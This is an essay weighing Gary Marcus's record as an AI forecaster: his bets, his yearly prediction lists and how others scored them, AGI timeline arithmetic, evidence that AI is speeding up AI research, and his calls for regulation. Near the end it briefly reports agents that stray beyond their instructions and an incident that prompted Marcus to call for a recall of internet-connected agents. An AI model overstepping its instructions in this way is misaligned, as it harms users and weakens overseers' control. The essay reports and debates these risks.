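In March 2025, Litt, who had helped to clarify the proof task, made a narrower bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu bet $250 that AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt would pay $750 if he lost, so the bet was worth taking only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

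*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), on the prediction market Manifold, gives the terms. By March 2030, AI had to do the research by itself, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would judge the result and said he would lean towards Besiroglu if it was unclear. The ability had to be repeatable, so one great paper would not normally be enough, but Litt thought an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself should settle the market.

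In February 2026 Litt announced that he expected to lose the bet, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Traders on Manifold were less sure, and in April they put the chance that he would lose at 63%. He conceded in August, less than 18 months into the five-year bet, after OpenAI published ten new results from Astra. The *Annals* had not yet accepted any AI-written paper, but Litt expected it to do so very soon.

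He explained his mistake in an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write them all. Instead, they became very good at "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do." This fits Marcus's warning that success in one area may not carry over to others.

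Litt's other mistake is a bigger problem for Marcus's argument. In 2025 the models could already recall far more mathematics than any person but did not do good research, so Litt inferred that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had thought, and others turned out to be unnecessary. He thinks the models still lack many human skills but make up for them with abilities no person has. Marcus also argues that neural networks won't manage certain tasks for a long time because they lack certain abilities, and that inference fails if they can do the tasks another way. Recalling thousands of papers may make up for a lack of insight in number theory, but it won't correct an obituary that gives the wrong cause of death.

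## Marcus's yearly predictions and how others have scored them

Most of Marcus's predictions, unlike his bet with Brundage, have no agreed terms and no judge. He has published a list of predictions for each year since 2024 and scored the first two lists himself. Others have scored some of the same predictions very differently.

### The wall of 2022

Critics most often hold the title of Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, against him. The text is more cautious. Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns," and cited a Google paper in which larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. Sam Altman responded, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

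OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3, by outside estimates, and it correctly answered the common-sense prompts that older models had failed. After that, increasing size alone seems to have brought smaller improvements. Marcus (2025) pointed out in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that xAI had used 15 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, yet the new model still made mistakes in basic arithmetic and spelling. By then, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared scaling laws to Moore's law, much as Marcus had in 2022.

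But progress continued because developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and to 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025), Marcus defended the essay as a claim about pure scaling. He granted that there had been "one more huge advance" since 2022 and that he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's report-writing agent, Deep Research, might work. He also counted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used fixed rules to grade some of its answers. But those rules are used only during training, so the finished system is still pure deep learning.

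Marcus's claim has held up so far if he meant that bigger models and more text would not be enough for AGI, and the companies' turn to new training methods supports that reading. If he meant that deep learning itself was near a wall, he was wrong, because reasoning models are deep learning too. The title fits the second reading better. Even the case for diminishing returns has weakened in 2026, because the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than before, though better methods may explain much of that.

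### Seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus tweeted seven short predictions for the year. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible caveat for o3. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka scored each prediction from 0 to 1, for a total of 3.25 out of 7.

| Prediction | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
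|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Hard to judge, but more true than false |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
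| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies everywhere were rushing to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia, which sells the chips, made enormous profits |

Habryka thought four out of seven would also be defensible but five would be a stretch. Marcus called the scoring uncharitable. He conceded that his prediction of 7 to 10 models was too low, but said there had been only about two when he made it, and that people were surprised he expected so many more. One reader replied that he would have won the point if he had written "7 or more." Marcus has the better case on profits, because he was writing about companies that build models, not about their chip supplier.

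Whether "no massive advance" came true depends on how one reads the words in parentheses. Marcus reads them as the test, which he passed because OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024, while Habryka reads them as an example, so that o3 counts against the prediction even though the public couldn't use it until 2025. Marcus says the prediction was risky, and he has a point, since a prediction market in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. But a disappointing GPT-5 would also have made him right, and he didn't say who would decide whether it was disappointing. When the model appeared in August 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that it was "underwhelming."

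Another reader suggested a more precise version, that no company would release a model in 2024 that, through larger-scale pretraining, improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That would have been fairly clearly correct, but the reader thought few informed people would have disputed it.

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" is even more ambiguous. It could mean that firms would adopt AI modestly and keep using it, or that little of their adoption would last. Nobody could have checked the second reading by the end of the year. Habryka judged the prediction by how fast adoption grew, and a US Census Bureau survey showed firms' use of AI growing at about 78% a year. Marcus looked at results instead, objecting that many companies had run trials without getting the returns they expected. Both can be right, because use can grow fast from a low base, and Carollo and colleagues found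 that most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all in 2026. Predicting a number, such as the share of firms using AI every week, would have prevented most of this argument.

### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, with high confidence in 17, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

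Many of the 17 predictions were very safe. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. He listed unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors as three separate predictions, although a single bad answer from a chatbot can be an example of all three. He also predicted that no system would do more than four of the ten Brundage tasks by the end of the year. Forecasters on Metaculus already favored him to win the bet on those tasks, which allowed AI two more years.

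Some of his other predictions were riskier. He wrote with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, though he could point to "could well" and say he was not wrong. He wrote with low confidence that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. This is arguably the most impressive prediction on the list, but it doesn't count towards the 16.

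### Grading 2,218 claims with language models

The largest outside scoring covers Marcus's whole newsletter. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and grade them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Claude graded every claim using its own judgment, and ChatGPT compared 164 themes with AI companies' documentation as a more conservative check.

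In this scoring, Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical ones. The creator gave some results by topic in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduced. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. It most strongly contradicted claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as the contradictions accumulated.

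No person checked the grades, and Claude's came without reasons or sources, so readers can't see why it accepted or rejected a claim. The creator conceded both points and also that it is awkward to have language models judge claims about language models. The overall percentage is hard to interpret because every claim counts equally. One of the supported claims is that "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." A writer who repeats safe claims like this can raise his average while being wrong about the few that matter most. The topic results are more useful, but the bubble claims were graded before AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026.

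### The 2026 list so far

Marcus offered "six or seven" predictions for 2026. The first, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, will almost certainly hold for 2026 by his own demanding standard. He admitted that few people would publicly disagree with it. He also expected work on world models and neurosymbolic AI to "escalate," and humanoid home robots to be "all demo and very little product," but gave no figures for either.

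His prediction that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections was riskier, because at the end of 2025 only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Epoch AI. The prediction looks right, since investors treated the Democrats' victory in November as bad news for AI companies. His last prediction, which would come true if the others failed, was that the list would be less accurate than the previous year's.

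The bubble prediction has the longest history. Marcus first warned in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In the summer of 2024 he sent Wired an essay predicting a collapse in 2025. He then wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had got the year wrong, and that it would take "days or weeks." At the turn of the year he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors." For 2026, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the year of "peak bubble," though he allowed that valuations might rise further before they fell.

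The market did fall sharply. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the Nasdaq dropped 18% and the broader S&P 500 dropped 12%, according to *The Market's Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* (Kotlikoff, 2026). In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia had lost 29% in six months and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost 54%. He conceded that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

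The timing only partly fits his 2026 prediction. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, noted that Oracle had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble." He was right about Oracle, but the Nasdaq didn't peak until October 2026. In mid-November, Marcus thought Anthropic would be lucky to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion it had hoped for. Even the lower figure is about eight times investors' valuation of the company in September 2025. The Nasdaq, despite its fall, was more than 40% higher in early December 2026 than in August 2024, when he wrote of "days or weeks."

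Falling share prices also don't show that his technical criticism was right. He attributed the sell-off largely to the midterms and to the sudden replacement of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company had been financing many of its own customers. In a headline summary in *Marcus on AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote of the Huang affair, "None of this was on my bingo card." People who disagree with him about the technology also expected a fall. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, forecast a market correction that year but thought it would not stop progress at the leading companies. Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, also called AI a bubble but compared it to electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). Both technologies changed the world after their investors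 lost money.

His prediction of modest profits has done better. Marcus wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter in which, by his account, Anthropic received heavy subsidies from Musk. Yet the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, so customers were clearly paying for their products. However capable their current models are, companies can also lose money because they compete on price and spend heavily on the next ones. Marcus predicted this competition too, but it would reduce profits even if models stopped hallucinating.

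### Why 16 out of 17 says little

A prediction that something won't happen this year is usually right, even if it will happen soon. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. Someone who predicts each January that it won't arrive that year has a 90% chance of being right, but the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who expects AGI quite soon could therefore make the same yearly prediction as Marcus.

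A correct prediction that AGI won't arrive in a given year is only weak evidence for the skeptic's view over the optimist's. If a skeptic puts the yearly chance at 1% and an optimist at 10%, a year without AGI is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely on the skeptic's view. Over three such years, the ratio rises to only about 1.3.

The score of 16 out of 17 has the same problem. If the predictions were independent and each had an 85% chance of coming true, Marcus would get at least 16 right about a quarter of the time. Predictions about hallucinations and reliability also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a very high score even more likely. To judge whether he did well, we need to know how likely informed people thought each prediction was beforehand.

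Forecasters usually deal with this by stating probabilities and scoring them. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 95% scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score about 0.90 and 0.36. Confidence therefore improves a forecaster's score only when it is justified, and an easy question gives nobody much of an advantage. Marcus's three levels of confidence are a step in this direction, but he hasn't attached numbers to them.

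Traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a small play-money market, have put odds on his longer-range predictions. They gave an 87% chance that specialized models would still beat general chatbots in many fields in 2029, but only a 32% chance that full-size humanoid home robots would still be demonstrations. If both predictions come true, the second should earn him much more credit. The market's creator found Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 list "somewhat debatable" and so decided to settle the questions by general consensus.

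### Forecasters who gave numbers

Epoch AI reviewed a survey that contains more informative predictions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
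| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Anyone can measure how far these forecasts were too high or too low. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on revenue. The starting figure for revenue was already out of date, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error. The respondents underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

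Marcus's predictions concern whether people can rely on the systems, which these benchmarks measure poorly. He predicted that agents would be "far from reliable" in 2025. An agent that scores 72.6% on simple computer tasks fails more than one in four, so he and the forecasters who expected rapid improvement could both be right. A prediction such as "no agent will complete 95% of OSWorld tasks by December" would have made his view as easy to check as theirs.

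Numerical predictions alone would still not have settled who is right about AGI. The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as those who expected them later. People can agree closely on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how relevant the scores are to AGI.

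## Does needing hybrid systems mean general AI is far off?

People also disagree about dates because they expect AGI to need different methods. Marcus expects it to need hybrids and concludes that it isn't near. Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. Pure deep learning will probably not reach AGI in the next few years.
2. If it doesn't, AGI will need hybrids or some other new method.
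3. A hybrid good enough for AGI will take a long time to develop.
4. So AGI is probably a long way off.

Marcus has mostly argued for the first two steps and seldom for the third, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the third. Someone could accept every criticism of neural networks and still expect AGI within five years because they think a company will find the right hybrid before then.

### A formula for the missing premise

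The chance of AGI by a given year, such as 2035, is s + (1 − s)h, where s is the chance that pure deep learning reaches it by then and h is the chance that hybrids or other new methods do if pure deep learning does not.

| | h = 10% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0% | 10% | 50% |
| s = 5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| s = 20% | 28% | 60% |

If Marcus could prove that pure deep learning will never be enough, s would be zero and the total would equal h. For someone who puts s at 5%, that proof would lower the total by less than five points, whereas raising h from 10% to 50% with s still at 5% would add 38 points. If two people agree that s is low, nearly all of their remaining disagreement about dates is about h.

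How soon hybrid systems could lead to general AI depends partly on why neural networks alone fall short. If general intelligence is much harder than expected, hybrids will probably struggle too. If networks lack only one part, such as a reliable memory, researchers may supply it soon.

Surveys of researchers mostly concern whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought this was unlikely or very unlikely (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Those who thought so could still expect another approach to succeed within a few years.

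### The 2022 exchange between Alexander and Marcus

Scott Alexander and Marcus debated in June 2022 whether AI needed a paradigm shift. Alexander had published five forecasts and offered to bet on them. Marcus answered with his own probabilities in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

| Claim | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will need a paradigm shift | 60% | 90% |
| AGI will need symbol manipulation | 34% | 80% |

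Marcus accepted the bets on both claims. As evidence he cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 researchers, in which larger models did better on many tasks but not on others. He also complained that Alexander had said he claimed proof, when he had claimed only evidence. Alexander edited the wording, then ended the exchange, noting that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. His reply survives on *Gary Marcus*, a page in an unofficial archive of his blog.

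They had trouble saying what would count as a paradigm shift. Marcus's example was a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory for storing and looking up symbolic statements. Today's coding agents, which keep notes in files and query databases, are at least close to that, though people dispute whether they count as hybrids. Marcus also foresaw an awkward outcome in which the first AGI is half language model and half something like Cyc, and both sides claim victory.

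These probabilities are about what AGI needs, and neither man attached a year to them, but they do limit s. If Marcus thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI doesn't need symbols, he can't think pure deep learning has more than a 20% chance of getting there by any particular date. Alexander's limit was 66%. With h at 10%, these limits give totals of 28% and 69%, and with h at 50%, they give 60% and 83%. The argument over symbols therefore matters much more for timelines if hybrids will be slow to develop than if they will be quick.

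Marcus named a result that would change his mind about scaling. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked which tasks a GPT-10 would still fail if it were just a bigger GPT-3, with no new ideas. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if such a model could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Companies have since added reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools to their models, so nobody is likely to build the purely scaled-up model his test requires.

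### Reasons to expect a long wait

The history of symbolic AI is the most obvious reason to put h low. Cyc still has no general common sense after four decades, and Belle and Marcus found in 2026 that hybrids lacked even a common framework. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected that if scaling kept working, powerful AI would arrive by 2040 or much sooner. If it didn't, he thought the path to AGI would be "much longer and more intractable."

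But slow progress in past decades is a poor guide to progress in the next one. Neural networks mostly disappointed for decades before 2012, then improved very quickly once there was enough data and computing power. Symbolic methods may need a similar change, such as an easier way to get knowledge into them.

The second problem is that nobody has a general method of turning what people know into symbols a program can reason with. Attempts to write that knowledge out by hand failed. A hybrid could draw on the enormous amount of knowledge in language models, but it would also inherit their errors. If Sutton's bitter lesson applies here, learned parts will also keep outperforming hand-built ones.

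Hybrids have also succeeded mainly where a program can check the answer. Marcus made a related point about science in April 2024, when he explained why he wouldn't have taken Musk's side of their proposed bet. He quoted a letter to Nature Biotechnology from the Berkeley professor Jennifer Listgarten. She called DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a fantastic feat, but thought protein structure was arguably the only problem in biology that the company could have tackled so successfully. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, which gave the system training data and a way to test its predictions. Most of biology lacks comparable data and tests, as does managing a hospital.

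Finally, AGI may need several inventions. Marcus's program has four steps: hybrid architectures, large stores of knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models. If each had an independent 60% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance of having all four by then would be 13%. If hybrid architectures already exist, the chance rises to 22%. The steps are probably not independent, though, since a system that learned good cognitive models might also acquire much of the knowledge in the process.

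### Reasons to expect a short one

In 2026 Alexander attacked the third step in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI and asks how long the next paradigm would take.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance on that scale in about 16 years. These are only the middle estimates. If t years have passed and today could equally well be any point in the wait, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is t/(t + x). For t = 9 and x = 3, that is 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. For an advance as big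 as deep learning, the 25% point comes after about five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI talk about similar dates.

Marcus thinks the missing pieces will take at least a decade. By the same formula, the chance of waiting that long is 47% for an advance like the transformer and 62% for one like deep learning. Alexander's argument therefore undermines any confidence that AGI can't come sooner, but it doesn't refute Marcus's timeline.

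The rule's only input is how long ago the last advance was, and Alexander's own list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010. The rule also predicts the date of the next big advance, which may not be the one that produces AGI. Alexander responds to a different worry, that the easy discoveries are gone. He says that the number of researchers has grown very fast and that AI will soon add to it, so he expects progress to be faster than the rule predicts.

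He has a better argument about what happens after the discovery. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into building bigger models. The computing power now exists, so a company could train a promising new design at enormous scale almost at once. Alexander expects the companies to ignore new paradigms as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had.

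This assumes that one of those proposals works. If the companies neglect the alternatives while scaling keeps producing results, there may be few to try. Money can speed up the training of a new system more easily than the search for the idea behind it.

The history of giving language models tools offers a rough idea of how long such a change takes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and added a Python interpreter by the following summer, so attaching a symbolic program took months. Getting good results took longer. Agents such as AutoGPT mostly got stuck in 2023, and Marcus did not call a coding agent the biggest advance since the language model until 2026. Three years is still much less than a decade, but this progress was in programming, where results are easy to check.

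Small teams can now build symbolic systems quickly as well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that they wrote with help from Claude. It searches for short programs that explain puzzles on colored grids. It solved 13.33% of the puzzles in the public version of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they report is better than either part could do alone. Neither score is high, and people had to tell AlexNot in advance which kinds of pattern to look for. That is practical for colored grids but not for most of what people do. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

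### AI as a researcher

If AI speeds up research, advances will take fewer years than human researchers alone would need. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

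METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

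The cause is less certain than the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

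METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One year of faster progress at one company is a weak basis for assuming the acceleration will compound.

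By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping the pace steady. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

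Suppose the right hybrid needs ten years of research at the pace of 2025. At double that pace, the work would take five years. If the pace then doubled again every year, the work would take two and a half years. Even the five-year case would move the end of Marcus's decade to the early 2030s.

The speed-up may not apply to this kind of work. METR measured how fast models improve on tasks with clear answers, and most of that improvement probably came from refining existing methods. That raises s, but it raises h only if AI also helps people invent new kinds of system, which is a much less well-specified task. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a new construction, which suggests that AI can sometimes invent things, but Lean could check that proof. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles,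 and found that they could not yet automate the organization.

This evidence makes an h of 10% by 2035 hard to defend. Companies have the money and computing power to develop a new design quickly, they already combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and AI is doing at least some of the research. But the evidence doesn't show that h is as high as 50%, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

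### Marcus's dates, and other people's

Marcus has nearly always said when AGI will not arrive.

| When he said it | Statement |
|---|---|
| 2022 | AI will not reach AGI by 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI will not surpass the smartest individual people by the end of 2025 |
| Turn of 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI will not do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 |
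| December 2026 | No AGI in 2027 |

He made the latest statement at the GITEX technology summit in Dubai, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. His reason was that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding.

The 2022 offer covered the next seven years, while the 2026 statements cover the next one or two. All five could prove right even if AGI arrived in 2030. Only his premise that the missing pieces will take at least a decade commits him to a long timeline, and he has defended that premise less than any other part of his view.

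It also fits poorly with what Marcus wrote at the turn of 2026. He expected predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025, "for a happy reason": the field had stopped putting all its effort into language models and become more open-minded. He thought this was the most likely route to real progress. If so, h should be rising, and his timeline should shorten as companies take his advice.

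How far off general AI is depends a lot on how much of today's AI the new system could keep. The summary of a podcast interview, *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025), presents Marcus as wanting to abandon language models and start over. Starting over would justify a low h. But he has more often described deep learning as one component among several, and in that case much of the work is already done.

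Others who want new methods disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. According to Voss, François Chollet said in 2024 that the focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network, has also come to doubt that scaling is enough. But in late 2025 he put a system that learns as well as a person only five to 20 years away, a range that begins well before Marcus's decade ends. *A Bear Case*, an essay from 2025, argues that no known line of progress will be enough for AGI, but its author declines to give a date. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely, which is compatible with a probability of 50% or more.

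## Doubting near-term general AI while urging regulation

Marcus has called for strict rules on AI since 2023, although he thinks general AI is far off. At a Senate hearing that May, he put AGI about 50 years away, according to Diziet (2023) in *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, and he asked for a new agency to review AI systems before their release. Two months earlier he had publicized Geoffrey Hinton's fears about AI, which surprised some people and led them to speculate on Twitter about what he really believed. Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed.

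### From a pause to a recall

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. More than 1,000 signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign a shorter statement about "the risk of extinction" that Sam Altman and others issued in May, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). The Taipei Times (2023) reported that extinction didn't concern him much, "at least for now," because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried more about companies building systems they could not control well.

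At the Senate hearing, he proposed a safety review before any widespread release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for drugs. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* also quotes his call for a "nimble monitoring agency." He also wanted a worldwide body to set standards, perhaps modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*.

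A month later, Marcus (2023) explained in *Replies to Senate Queries* how the review might work. A company planning a large-scale release would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. He also wanted public funding for AI that can reason about human values, and he considered generative AI a poor foundation for this.

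Gary Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) is about harms that AI companies leave to others, such as misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that the companies resembled factories that once dumped chemicals in the water and left society to deal with them. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) opposed a plan in Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate later dropped the plan by 99 votes to 1.

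By May 2026 he was also worried about bad laws. Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026), in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, an article for Fortune, proposed judging each bill in three stages:

1. Replace "AI" with "software" in the text. If existing law already covers the harm, the relevant agency should explain how, and legislators should not pass a new law.
2. If it doesn't, weigh what the bill would do to harm, national security, innovation and competition.
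3. Check that the rule targets whoever can prevent the harm, that the harm won't simply move to an unregulated substitute, that legislators can revise the rule, and that an agency can enforce it.

Marcus's demands grew more urgent in the autumn. In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement in late September that largely lets AI companies police themselves. Marcus objected in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later he warned that AI would cost lives, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In October, after news of a serious incident involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that such agents were like cars with defective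 brakes, and he urged the government to recall them until companies could fix them. Anadolu Ajansı reports that in December he again called for FDA-style rules, this time international, so that companies could not move to countries with laxer ones.

### Mediocre AI with too much access

Marcus mainly argues that a system can be dangerous without being very intelligent. In 2023 he called this "MAI risk," for mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. The expected harm is roughly the number of uses, times the chance of a harmful error, times the damage each error does. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a day and gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers, or 100 times a day. If the next version halves the error rate but gets four times as many questions, it will give dangerous advice 200 times a day. A technology can therefore do more harm each year even as it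 improves, and even if it never comes close to AGI.

The damage an error causes depends on what the system can access. Marcus wrote that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world." He was alarmed that a startup had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any software.

His technical criticism supports this argument for regulation. He told Hoffmann that language models can't be relied on to follow instructions not to lie or discriminate. If he is right, a company can't make its product safe through good instructions alone, which gives outsiders a reason to test it.

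However, the argument has become harder to separate from AI's growing abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Marcus's essay on the recall quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, who considers the industry's products more capable and riskier than those of six months earlier. The case for a recall still doesn't require AGI, because an agent can be very good at hacking and bad at staying within its instructions. But the danger now comes partly from competence, which Marcus's word "mediocre" leaves out.

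### Whether warnings feed the hype

Marcus accuses AI companies of exaggerating what their products can do, so critics can ask whether his own warnings help those companies. He has criticized the companies' warnings on similar grounds, telling Hendrix that they talk about doomsday to distract people from problems they don't know how to fix. He named Anthropic's Dario Amodei as perhaps the worst offender.

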